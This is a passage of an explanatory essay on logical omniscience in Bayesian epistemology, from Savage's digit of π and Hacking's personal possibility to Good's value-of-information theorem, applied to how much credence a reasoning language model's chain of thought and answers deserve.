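# When pure computation counts as evidence for reasoning AI systems

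## Why probability theory leaves no room for learning by calculation

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that uses probability theory to study how degrees of belief should fit together and how evidence should change them. Probability theory works well for what people learn by observation but poorly for what they learn by thinking. This old weakness matters for judging how much confidence the answers of AI systems deserve, because many of these systems now write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer a question.

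In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described the problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π already settles the digit, so a person who complied fully with probability theory would have to compute it before betting, even if the computing cost more than the prize. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a study of how a program could assign probabilities to mathematical statements, uses the 87,653rd digit. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if that digit is a 7. Before calculating, a bettor will think $10 a fair price, since there are ten possible digits and she has no reason to favour one. After calculating, she will value the ticket at either $100 or nothing. She has reasonably changed her mind without observing anything outside her own working, and the standard theory has no place for such a change.

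### The rules for credences

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The number can be read roughly as a price for a bet on the claim. In a simplified example from Hanti Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022), someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim can accept paying $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

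Now picture a list of all the ways things might be, exactly one of which is real. A claim corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. Credences should then obey three axioms:

- No credence is negative.
- The whole list has credence 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences.

These axioms constrain credences at a single moment. The rule for changing them is conditionalization: on learning E, the new credence in H equals the old credence in H given E. In symbols, with Cr for credence,

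new Cr(H) = Cr(H given E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E).

Updating on E means ruling out every possibility in which E is false and multiplying the probabilities of the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before the update, it still is afterwards.

The same rule is often handier in terms of odds, the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its negation. Write the rule once for H and once for not-H, divide the first by the second, and Cr(E) cancels:

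new odds on H = old odds on H × Cr(E given H) / Cr(E given not-H).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Lin's example of learning from evidence is the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed starlight bending around the Sun as general relativity predicts. For illustration, suppose a physicist had a credence of 0.3 in the theory and thought the bending only 10% likely if the theory was false. The theory entails the bending, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10. Odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, and the credence rises to about 0.81.

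### Why every theorem already has credence 1

A logical truth holds in every possibility on the list. The whole list has credence 1, so the logical truth has credence 1 too.

Consequences come out in much the same way. If A entails B, then B is true wherever A is true, and perhaps in some other possibilities as well. By the third axiom,

Cr(B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B and not A),

and since the added term cannot be negative, B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner who obeys the axioms is therefore certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what she knows. The name for this condition is logical omniscience.

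Even if arithmetic is not part of logic, a bettor who is certain of the ordinary axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of the correct digit of π, because it follows from those axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Of the ten claims running from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", the true one must have credence 1 and the rest credence 0 before any calculation, so a credence of 0.1 in each is wrong whatever the digit is, though it looks sensible.

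The betting argument for the axioms has the same result built in. In its usual form, the argument is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The bettor who values the ticket at $10 is already in that position. If the digit isn't a 7, she will pay $10 for a ticket that cannot win; if it is, she will sell for $10 a ticket that is certain to pay $100. A bookmaker only needs to know the digit to exploit her. The argument therefore applies to someone who hasn't finished a calculation just as it does to someone whose opinions conflict.

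Nor does finishing the sum help, as far as conditionalization goes. Let T be the truth that she has just proved. Then

Cr(H given T) = Cr(H and T) / Cr(T) = Cr(H) / 1 = Cr(H).

A logical truth has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so learning it eliminates no possibilities, the likelihood ratio is 1, and credences stay the same. Bayesians usually treat having no new evidence as learning a logical truth, because this keeps credences from changing for no reason. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the convention also rules out good changes of mind, such as Einstein's in 1915, when he worked out that his new theory explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

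### Omniscience as an ideal

*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved. It is hard to say that it was, particularly since the first proof Andrew Wiles presented publicly contained an error. Mathematicians also had to discover that the axiom of choice, Zorn's lemma and the well-ordering theorem are equivalent, given the other standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who had ever assigned different credences to the three violated the probability axioms.

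Many Bayesians accept all this and reply that omniscience is an ideal which people can only approach. They have a serious argument, which starts from the idea that surely a person ought to accept what follows by one easy step from what she already accepts. In David Christensen's example, a hiker is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and confident that she is near one, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Her thinking has gone wrong. But in some systems of logic, a sequence of easy steps can reach every consequence in first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), so someone who never failed to take such a step would also meet the demand for omniscience.

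Dogramaci blocks the slide with an idea from Gilbert Harman. Nobody has to believe consequences that don't interest her, but if a question does or should interest her, she must accept the answer when it is a simple consequence of what she knows, or one that she recognises. By this standard the hiker is at fault. The bettor is not, because although she cares a great deal about the digit, its value is neither a simple consequence of what she knows nor one that she has recognised yet. This seems right. But even if the defenders of the ideal were correct, a reasoner with nothing left to deduce is no guide to how confident one should be halfway through a proof. Ian Hacking's repair, also from 1967, starts with a person who still has deductions to make, and requires her to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one.

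### How a reasoning model works through a problem

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a huge collection of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The program splits the user's question, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. The weights stay the same while the text grows, and since each new token becomes input for the following ones, the model can use its own output much as the bettor uses scratch paper.

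A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2024) gives an example from GPT-4, which did not routinely reason before replying. When a user asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, GPT-4 answered no, then showed its working, got 420, and took back its first answer, though no one had corrected it.

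A reasoning model is a language model trained by its developer to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one way to train such a model. For each question, the training program sampled 16 responses from the model, each with its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. It rewarded correct final answers and the proper format, and adjusted the weights to make the better responses more likely. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. During training, the model's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Because the weights improved as the responses lengthened, these figures don't show how much the extra writing helped by itself.

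### What counts as pure computation

Pure computation is processing that adds no information about the world to what the reasoner already has. For a model that has begun to answer, that information is in its weights and its prompt.

"No information" needs careful reading, because the reasoner plainly gains something from the computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same puzzle in information theory. On the classical measures, deterministic processing cannot meaningfully add information, yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules of the game and a learning procedure, without studying human games. The paper traces this conflict to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, and logical omniscience rests on much the same assumption. So the definition is best read as calling a computation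 pure if such an observer could have got the result from the weights and the prompt alone, though a limited reasoner may still gain a lot from it.

A computation remains pure with respect to a question even when the model samples its tokens at random. The random draws are not in the prompt or the weights, and they can produce different chains of reasoning for the same question. But a given draw is equally probable whether or not the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and it provides no evidence about the digit. Similarly, a mathematician who tosses a coin to decide which case to try first learns nothing about the theorem from the toss.

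Recall of training data is a harder case, because the weights carry a great deal of information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, imagine asking a model about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can connect the two facts. They proved a version of this for a simple case, a model trained only on neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables. For two variables that never appeared together, the model's direct estimate is a flat guess, and estimating through the variables in between is more accurate. In their experiments with small models and artificial data, intermediate steps helped only when the training samples came from local clusters like these.

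This kind of recall counts as pure computation because the model already held both facts. Pure computation is therefore broader than logical learning, which is finding out by reasoning that a claim is a logical or mathematical truth, or that one claim entails another. A fact about the climate of Paris is neither of these, but a model can still become more confident about the weather by pure computation if its training has already supplied the relevant facts.

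Many models can also write a program, have a computer run it and read the result. Garrabrant and colleagues supply the right test for whether this is pure computation or observation. They consider a computer whose program is known. Thinking alone could determine the output if the program works out whether a digit of π is even, but not if its input depends on a hidden coin toss. Running code that computes the digit is therefore pure computation, although the model has to trust the machine, a small issue that also arises with its own arithmetic. Running code that reads a clock, a sensor or a file the model has never seen is observation.

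A web search is not pure computation, because it brings in text that was in neither the model's weights nor its prompt, even when the search is for a theorem. A model that finds a page stating the 87,653rd digit has learned what somebody published, so its evidence for the digit is testimony.

One answer can combine all of these. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, describes models that think between calls to outside tools. In that case, "pure" describes stretches of the work rather than the whole answer. The model's computation between one search and the next is pure relative to everything it has read so far.

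### The model and its reader

Whether recall provides new information also depends on who receives it. When a model retrieves the climate of Paris from its weights, the answer is new information to a user who didn't know it, but not to the model.

A model's chain of thought is its own deduction, and the model is in the same position as Savage's bettor. Savage and Hacking were writing about people, so extending the problem to models is an inference. It assumes that something in the model plays the part of a credence, such as the probability it would give to each answer if it had to stop and answer at once. Under that assumption, the problem applies in full. The prompt and weights are the same at the end of the chain as at the beginning. If the model's credences obeyed the axioms and changed only by conditionalization on new facts about the world, a thousand tokens of pure computation could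 not change them.

For a reader, the model's answer is an observed fact about a machine, like the reading on a gauge. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions like the one about π right, its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong digits, and it answers 7. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05/9, or 171, so a reader who began at odds of 1 to 9 that the digit is 7 should move to 19 to 1, a credence of 0.95. She can do this without following the reasoning, and often she has to. OpenAI, for example, says that developers who use its models through its programming interface cannot see the reasoning tokens. But her starting credence of 0.1 breaks the axioms just as the bettor's did, so the requirement of omniscience must be relaxed somewhat for her too on mathematical questions, though not on questions about the weather.

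Humans and machines can each take either role. A person who works through the chain and checks each step is making the deduction herself, and a model that receives another model's answer is a reader. This leaves two questions. When may the model change its credence if it has observed nothing new? And how far should the reader change hers if she has observed only that a certain machine gave a certain answer?

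## Hacking's account of learning by calculation

Ian Hacking traced the problem to the list of possibilities used in the standard theory. That list includes only what logic allows, so a theorem is true in every possibility even before anyone has proved it. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) uses a longer list, which also includes outcomes that logic forbids but that the person reasoning hasn't yet found to be impossible. Calculation can then rule out possibilities, as observation does.

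Savage had asked whether the theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes, and he suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox. Hacking replied with weaker rules for credences and an argument about when someone who follows them should stop and think.

### Ignorance of mathematics and ignorance of the world

The bettor on π knows a method for finding her digit and lacks only the time or money to use it. Hacking noticed that people often lack a method too. Sometimes an algorithm (a mechanical method) would settle the question but the person doesn't know it, and for some classes of question no algorithm exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly sort the logical truths of first-order logic from all the other sentences, however fast the computer running it.

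Taking computing time into account would be enough to handle the case of the bettor, who can work out the answer if she thinks it worth the time. Someone who has no method for finding the answer also needs credences that are reasonable while she remains ignorant, which may be forever.

Hacking used soap films to argue that one theory can cover both ignorance of this sort and ignorance about the weather. Suppose an engineer wants the surface of least area that spans a bent loop of wire. She can use mathematics, or she can dip the wire in soapy water and look, because surface tension pulls the film into a shape whose area no small change would reduce. Mathematics would give her a priori knowledge, the kind that doesn't rest on observation, and the soap would give her empirical knowledge. But she starts with the same uncertainty and will build the same thing whichever method she uses, so a theory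 meant to guide action doesn't need to separate the two. One method may still be more reliable than the other, since a film can settle into a surface that is smaller than any similar one but not the smallest of all, and a long derivation can contain a mistake.

Hacking also attached credences to sentences rather than to sets of logical possibilities. If a claim is just the set of logical possibilities in which it is true, then all theorems are the same claim, and nobody can be surer of one than of another. But "1+1=2" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is 7" are different sentences, even if both are true in every logical possibility, so someone can be surer of the first. This suits language models fairly well, since they already calculate probabilities for strings of words, although the probability that a string comes next is not a credence that it is true.

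### What is possible for a person

A sentence is personally possible for someone if she does not know it to be false. Hacking uses "know" in the sense that matters to an examiner, who gives a candidate no marks for the conclusion of a proof until she has drawn it, even if she has written down the premises. Someone may know P, know that if P then Q, and understand how to combine such sentences, yet not know Q because it hasn't occurred to her to combine these ones. Hacking therefore refused to assume that people know even the easy consequences of what they know. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring quote his warning that rules which automatically credit people with such knowledge lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

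With knowledge understood in this way, two of the three axioms become weaker:

- If a person knows that a sentence is a logical truth, her credence in it is 1.
- If she knows that two sentences cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of her credences in each.

Credences still cannot be negative. The bettor on π now breaks no rule. She knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so her ten credences must add up to 1, and they do. She doesn't know which digit it is, so nothing forbids her 0.1 for each. (Daniel Garber later complained that this builds the notion of knowledge into the theory of credence.)

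The ordinary rules of probability apply again one at a time as a person learns some logic. Imagine a student with credences in A, in B and in a complicated formula C. Before she has looked at the structure of C, there are eight personally possible combinations of true and false, and she may have any credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Once she works out that C is equivalent to "A or B", only four combinations remain possible, and her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she then proves that A and B exclude each other, she can rule out one more combination, and her credence in C must equal the sum exactly.

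These rules govern her credences at each stage but not how they change from one stage to the next. Hacking pointed out that the standard theory has the same gap. Cr(H given E) is only a ratio of two credences that she holds now. The theory needs the further assumption that she should adopt this ratio as her new credence in H when she learns E. Hacking called this the dynamic assumption, and it is the same as conditionalization. The Dutch book argument for the axioms does not establish it, because that argument concerns bets placed at a single time.

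In the standard theory, conditionalizing on a theorem changes nothing, since the theorem already has credence 1. On the longer list, a theorem can have a lower credence, so conditionalizing on it can change other credences. Suppose the bettor proves, partway through her work, that the digit is odd. This rules out the five even digits, and her credence in each odd digit rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because she divides by 0.5, her earlier credence that the digit was odd. Similarly, a model's credence may properly change during a chain of thought when the working has ruled out a possibility that was still open for it.

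### Bets between equals

A bookie who knew the digit could still take the bettor's money, but this doesn't show that the bettor is irrational. On the usual understanding, the facts alone decide who wins a bet on a mathematical sentence, so a bet on an unproved theorem is already certain to win. Hacking considered bets that pay only once someone has found out the truth. He then proved a revised Dutch book theorem, in which the guaranteed loss must occur in every outcome still possible for the bettor. People who break the weakened axioms are open to such a loss, and people who obey them are not.

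An example from Dogramaci shows the difference the revision makes. A forecaster gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.5, snow 0.5, and "rain or snow" only 0.75. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on rain and another on snow for $0.50 each, and buys from her a $1 ticket on "rain or snow" for $0.75. These trades leave her $0.25 down. If it only rains or only snows, she collects $1 and pays $1. If it does neither, no money moves. So if she knows that it can't do both, she can see that she will lose $0.25 whatever happens. But if both remain possible for her, the loss is no longer guaranteed, because if it did both she would collect $2, pay $1 and finish $0.75 ahead.

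Some philosophers would rather not rest a theory of belief on betting. According to *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona 2023), Richard Pettigrew has shown that an argument from accuracy reaches the same conclusion. The argument needs a way to score credences against the truth, and one suitable score is the squared distance, so that a credence of 0.6 is penalized 0.16 if the sentence is true and 0.36 if it is false. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a sentence and 0.6 in its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so her total penalty is 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her total penalty would have been 0.50 in either case, so she could have been more accurate whatever the facts were.

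Suppose she hasn't recognised the second sentence as the negation of the first, perhaps because it is long and awkwardly written. Then her list of possibilities includes one in which both are true, where her penalty would be 0.32, against 0.50 for the alternative. No rival set of credences beats hers in every possibility on her list, so the charge fails. Dogramaci rejects the standard accuracy argument on the ground that accuracy and rationality are different things, and people who doubt the demand for omniscience won't be reassured to hear that omniscient people are accurate. Pettigrew's version largely avoids this objection, because people are at fault under it only for inaccuracy they are already in a position to detect.

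### What a calculation is worth

So far the theory allows for ignorance but doesn't explain why anyone should end it. Hacking uses a small decision problem to supply a reason. A bettor faces a question in binary arithmetic, and three answers, A, B and C, are still possible for her, with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She wins $2 if she correctly names A or B, $4 if she correctly names C, and nothing if she is wrong.

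A guess is worth the same whichever answer she picks, since 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 are both $0.80. If she does the calculation first, she will name the right answer, though she can't yet tell which it will be. Her expected winnings are

0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40.

Calculating is therefore worth $1.60 more than guessing, before costs. If each inference costs her $0.25 in time and effort, six inferences cost $1.50 and leave her $0.10 better off than guessing would. Seven cost $1.75, so she would do better to guess.

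The same reasoning applies to Savage's digit. Suppose someone offers the bettor the $100 ticket on 7 for $10, a price at which she expects to break even. If she computes the digit first, she will buy only if it is a 7, so she expects to gain 0.1 × $90, or $9. She should compute it only if that costs less than $9. This reasoning involves no paradox and doesn't require us to assume that she knew the digit all along.

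Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case in which following the standard theory would be absurd. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb at noon unless John Watson solves a logic puzzle that takes experts hours. Seconds before noon, Watson hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a nearby note, which he could read with a tiny effort. By the usual axioms, Watson is already certain of the solution, so he would gain nothing from the effort and ought not to look. Hacking's list still includes many possible solutions for Watson, so looking at the note is worth almost any effort.

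The general result behind these cases is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If information is free, then by a person's present lights the expected value of getting it before she chooses is at least as great as the expected value of choosing now. The proof takes only a few lines. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the results she might get. If she chooses now, she must pick one option for all of them, and its value is an average over the results:

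value of choosing now = the best option's average of [Cr(Eᵢ) × its expected value given Eᵢ].

If she waits, she can choose separately for each result:

value of waiting = the sum of [Cr(Eᵢ) × the expected value of the best option given Eᵢ].

Whatever the result, the option she would choose after learning it is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without it. So the expected value of choosing after learning the result cannot be lower than that of choosing before, and it is higher if she gives any credence to a result that would lead her to a better choice. If the information has a price, she should pay when the price is less than the difference between the two expected values.

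The theorem has several premises, and calculation can violate most of them. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the prizes or the options. The reasoner must be able to foresee the possible results and assign credences to them. She must expect to conditionalize on the result and then choose the best option by her new credences. What she thinks she has learned must also be true. For example, an offer can expire before a slow calculation finishes, and some reasoners get worse answers when they reason for longer, as evidence about language models later in this report will show.

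If the binary bettor's calculation comes out right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, then calculating is worth 0.9 × $2.40, or $2.16, and the gain over guessing shrinks to $1.36. At $0.25 per inference, five inferences are still worthwhile, but six no longer are.

Deciding whether to calculate also leads to a regress, because working out that calculation beats a guess by $1.60 is itself a calculation. If it takes two inferences, a bettor who then works through the six-step problem has spent $2.00 to gain $1.60, and she would have done better to guess at once. Asking first whether the estimate is worth making wouldn't have solved the problem, since that question also takes thought, as does deciding whether to ask it.

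This is probably the sort of thing that made Savage suspect a paradox, but it does not produce a contradiction. Good's theorem ranks the actions open to a person, given her credences, but does not require her to work out the ranking before she acts. At some level she has to rely on habit, and her habits can be good ones, such as pausing over large bets and ignoring small ones. For a reasoning model, training presumably supplies the habits. DeepSeek-AI's model came to write longer responses during training, though the procedure never required it to work out whether another paragraph was worth writing.

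### Does the theory excuse too much?

Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that if people are judged only by what they know, the easiest way to be rational may be to avoid thinking. Skipper and Bjerring endorse this objection. Hacking's theory doesn't require a person to recognise even the most trivial consequences of what she believes. A bookie who is as ignorant as the bettor can't exploit an inconsistency that neither has noticed, so a person counts as rational as long as she is unaware of being inconsistent. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that the theory doesn't represent the modest skill at logic that ordinary people have.

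Hacking anticipated the complaint. He wrote that the Dutch book argument had served as a club to drive people into reasoning, and that "There may be a better club to hand." He meant Good's principle. Skipper and Bjerring take him to mean a Dutch book made by an equally ignorant bookie, but that would be a feeble argument, much weaker than Good's principle. Christensen's hiker knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near one is in danger, but she fails to combine the two. This doesn't violate the weakened axioms. Her mistake is that she doesn't think about the matter at all, even though it would take little effort and a bear is so dangerous.

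Pettigrew builds his account of irrational ignorance on this idea. A person is at fault for not knowing a logical truth when the expected benefit of working it out outweighs the time and effort required. The standard rightly varies from person to person. A logic teacher who has derived De Morgan's laws a hundred times has no excuse for doubting them, while a student in her first week may have a good one. The account needs no separate line between blatant contradictions and subtle ones, because subtle ones take more effort to find. It also explains why logical omniscience looked like an ideal. For a being that could reason instantly and without effort, every deduction that might improve a decision would be worth making. Its experiments would still take time and resources, so it would have no similar duty to know every fact about the world.

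A serious gap remains because Good's theorem measures the value of thinking by the credences a person already has. If the binary bettor instead has credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with no good reason for them, a guess at A is worth $1.96 and calculating is worth $2.02. The gain is only $0.06, so even a single inference at $0.25 costs more than it is worth. She is then right, by the theorem's standard, not to check her baseless confidence. To criticise her, we need an account of where her credences came from, which neither the weakened axioms nor Good's theorem can supply.

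A rule about credences at a single time can't require people to respect easy steps while excusing failures on hard ones, because easy steps add up to hard ones. Elga and Rayo show that if a person's credence never falls at any link in a chain of obvious entailments, it is at least as high at the end as at the start. Repairing Hacking's account with such a rule would therefore bring back the demand he set out to remove.

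Skipper and Bjerring avoid this by describing what a person could come to believe instead of what she already believes. They represent her resources by n, the number of inference steps she can perform with a given set of rules. If B follows from A within n steps and her credence in A is x, then some piece of reasoning of at most n steps would leave her with a credence of at least x in B. Someone who is 70% confident that it is raining can, in one step, become at least 70% confident that it is raining or snowing. The chain no longer collapses, since a sentence two steps away may be out of reach for someone who can take only one. When n is 0 she can't reason at all, and as n grows without limit she approaches omniscience.

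In their model, each impossible world is a set of sentences, and reasoning adds to it whatever follows in n steps without changing its probability. Suppose that the bettor on π has ten worlds, each containing the axioms of arithmetic and a different claim about the digit. If she can derive from the axioms that the digit is 7, that sentence is added to all ten worlds and gets credence 1. But the world containing the claim that the digit is 3 still contains it and keeps its probability of 0.1, so she ends up certain that the digit is 7 and 10% confident that it is 3. To avoid this, she also needs to do what Hacking described and eliminate the worlds that have turned out to be impossible.

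The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago question whether a theory of what people can infer has any bearing on what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a person who drew every inference within her reach would fill her mind with useless conclusions, and they doubt that a formal theory should specify which ones to draw. Good's principle can guide that choice. The number n marks what a person is able to work out, and the effort required and the stakes determine which parts of it are worth working out.

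Elga and Rayo instead give up the idea that a person has just one set of credences. They describe two people trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other has access to the information when writing an essay but not when filling in the blanks. Elga and Rayo would give such a person several coherent sets of credences, each in force under different conditions, and judge her choices by the set in force at the time. As her attention moves, new batches of obvious consequences become available to her. This seems a better description of the puzzle solver than Hacking's, which requires deciding whether she knows the word, or the standard one, which implies that she can't fail to use it.

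Dogramaci raises a deeper worry about theories of this kind, directed at Robert Williams's version, in which the list contains whatever might be true according to the person. Dogramaci argues that nobody could ever break the rules on that version, because any apparent mistake can be explained away by adding possibilities to the list. A logic student who has followed a correct proof and is certain of every premise can still say that the conclusion might be false, which puts that possibility on her list. Likewise, on this version, the forecaster who gave "rain or snow" only 0.75 must have thought that it might both rain and snow.

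Hacking's own version is less open to objection, because it depends on what a person knows and not on what she is prepared to say might be so. But a stubborn student could refuse to believe the conclusion of a proof, and then she wouldn't know it. Dogramaci therefore replaces "knows" with "is in a position to know", and adds Harman's condition that the question does or should interest her. He also argues that the basic rules concern reasoning over time. If a person is considering a sentence along with evidence from which she can know it, she must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. If she can see that P is never true without Q, but her credence in Q is lower than her credence in P, she must raise her credence in Q or lower her credence in P. The rules about what credences she should have at a given moment then follow from rules about how to reach them. On this account, the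 stubborn student is at fault for failing to become certain of the conclusion on the basis of the proof. But Dogramaci leaves "in a position to know" undefined, and most of the hard cases will depend on what it means.

Pettigrew instead argues that ruling out a possibility and setting a credence are separate mental processes, and that the link between them can fail. A teacher who has proved a formula many times may, through some lapse, give it a credence of one half. She then breaks the rule, however many possibilities her list first included.

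Staffel and De Bona add what may be the best reply, which is that the rules are more restrictive when credences change. Suppose the forecaster's list can include any outcomes at all, even ones in which it snows and "rain or snow" is false. At most 0.25 of her credence can go to outcomes where "rain or snow" is false, and her credence in snow is 0.5. Even if the whole 0.25 goes to snowy outcomes, the other half of her credence in snow goes to outcomes where "rain or snow" is true. So when she learns that it is snowing, her credence in "rain or snow" must be at least 0.5. If it is 0.25, she has made a mistake, and no change to her list can justify it unless her original credences change too.

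### When the calculation is wrong

Hacking's theory depends on knowledge, and nobody can know a falsehood. But a person who has made a mistake feels as sure as one who hasn't, and rules out possibilities in the same way. Staffel and De Bona consider what she should do next, using the example of Bob, who wants to hang a swing from a tree and calculates whether the tree can bear the load. He is well able to do the mathematics, but he makes an error and gets the result that the swing is safe. They ask whether he should now be confident that it is.

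They use Pettigrew's updating rule, superconditionalization. A person assigns weights to her personally possible outcomes so that her credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. When she rules some outcomes out, she scales up the weights on the rest. The rule differs from conditionalization only in that what she learns need not be a sentence she had already given a credence. It suits the student who discovers what a formula means, since she may never have considered the sentence that states her discovery.

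The usual argument for such a rule fails if the thing learned is false. Staffel and De Bona show this with a small set of bets. Someone has a credence of 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E", so her credence in X given E is 0.5. She plans, wrongly, to have a credence of only 0.4 in X once she is certain of E. A bookie sells her a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if X and E are both true, and another for $0.08 that pays $0.40 if E is false. When she becomes certain of E, he buys from her, for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if X is true. If E is true, the two tickets involving X cancel out and she loses $0.08. If she became certain of E by mistake and E is false, the $0.08 ticket pays her $0.40, and she finishes $0.32 ahead if X is also false. Since she can make money by following her plan, the bets don't prove that the plan is bad.

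Michael Rescorla repairs the argument by making the last bet void if E is false, so that she loses $0.08 in every case. Staffel and De Bona extend arguments of this kind to the longer list of possibilities and prove that superconditionalization is the only safe plan, whether the thing learned is true or false, empirical or logical. So if we take Bob's certainty as given, he ought to reason from it and conclude that the swing is safe.

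Staffel and De Bona recognize that many readers will find this too lenient, and they discuss several responses. One is to accept it. If a tree expert had confused two species and told Bob that his was the strong one, Bob would have been reasonable to believe it, and on this view an arithmetic mistake is no different. Another is to accept the rule for what follows from a certainty, but judge separately whether the person should have been certain. A third is to give up personal possibilities and treat Bayesian theory as an account of what the evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked it out. On that account, Bob's evidence supported the right answer all along. Staffel and De Bona don't choose among these three. They are less convinced by the suggestions that the theory merely describes how people think, or that no one may ever update on a falsehood.

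When assessing a long piece of written reasoning, it seems most useful to judge the certainty separately from what follows from it, because a careful examiner does the same, taking marks off where the mistake occurred and then checking whether the rest was done properly. This approach also handles the bettor who saw no need to think because of her baseless 0.98, since her fault lies in how she arrived at that number.

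None of these philosophers discusses language models, but their results can be applied to a chain of thought that contains a wrong step. This assumes, as before, that something in the model functions as a credence. Suppose the model is working on the binary bettor's problem, the true answer is C, and an early slip leads it to rule C out. Its credences in A, B and C change from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A later, correct step rules out A, which leaves the model certain of B. That certainty is worthless, even though the model followed the rule perfectly after the slip.

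Once an answer's credence falls to zero, further updating by this rule can't raise it, because the rule multiplies the surviving credences by a common factor and any multiple of zero is zero. Yet models sometimes change their answers. In Lombrozo's example, GPT-4 was asked for 60% of 700 and retracted its first answer after showing its working. Either it was never fully certain of that answer, or it did something the rule doesn't describe.

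The safer course for any reasoner that can slip is to learn something weaker from its own working. The bettor need not conclude that the answer is C. She can conclude that her calculation came out as C, which is true even if she has blundered. Suppose again that it is right 90% of the time, and that its errors fall evenly on the two wrong answers. Then her credence in C becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22,

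or about 0.82. A and B keep about 0.09 each, and a second look can bring either of them back. It also restores a premise of Good's theorem, because what she has learned is now true.

Small doubts of this kind add up over a long chain. If each of twenty steps is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.99^20, again about 0.82. The conclusion may be somewhat more probable than that, since a flawed argument can still arrive at the truth. But a model that treats each line as settled once it is written will be more confident than its error rate justifies, even if it never breaks a rule.

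A person who reads the chain and finds the wrong step is in a better position than the model was. She can still accept that the later steps are correct, and therefore that the answer would be B if C were ruled out, but she no longer has a reason to think that C is ruled out. If she started with the bettor's credences and accepts the step that excludes A, her credences in B and C should stay in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, which makes them about 0.67 and 0.33.

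## Raising confidence in a theory by finding that it explains known facts

Most of the calculations so far settled a mathematical question, such as a digit of π. A calculation can also change how confident someone should be in a theory about the physical world, and the best-known case is Einstein's work on Mercury. The perihelion of Mercury's orbit, its nearest point to the Sun, moves forward a little each century. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Newton's theory didn't account for all of this movement. The unexplained part was about 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. In 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity that it should be 43.

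The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians can't explain why this result should have made anyone more confident in the theory. Let T be general relativity and E the fact about Mercury. By Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional credence,

Cr(T given E) = Cr(T) × Cr(E given T) / Cr(E).

In 1915 E was common knowledge, so Cr(E) = 1. If E is certain, it is also certain on the assumption that T is true, so Cr(E given T) = 1. The equation becomes

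Cr(T given E) = Cr(T) × 1 / 1 = Cr(T),

and E gives no support to T. The same goes for Copernicus, who relied on observations collected over thousands of years, and for Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established. A little doubt about E hardly helps. If a physicist's credence in E is 0.99 and T entails E, then becoming certain of E raises a credence of 0.3 in T only to 0.303.

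The bending of starlight does not raise this problem, because nobody had observed it before 1919. Yet physicists have generally regarded Mercury's orbit as the strongest early test of general relativity.

### Two questions about old evidence

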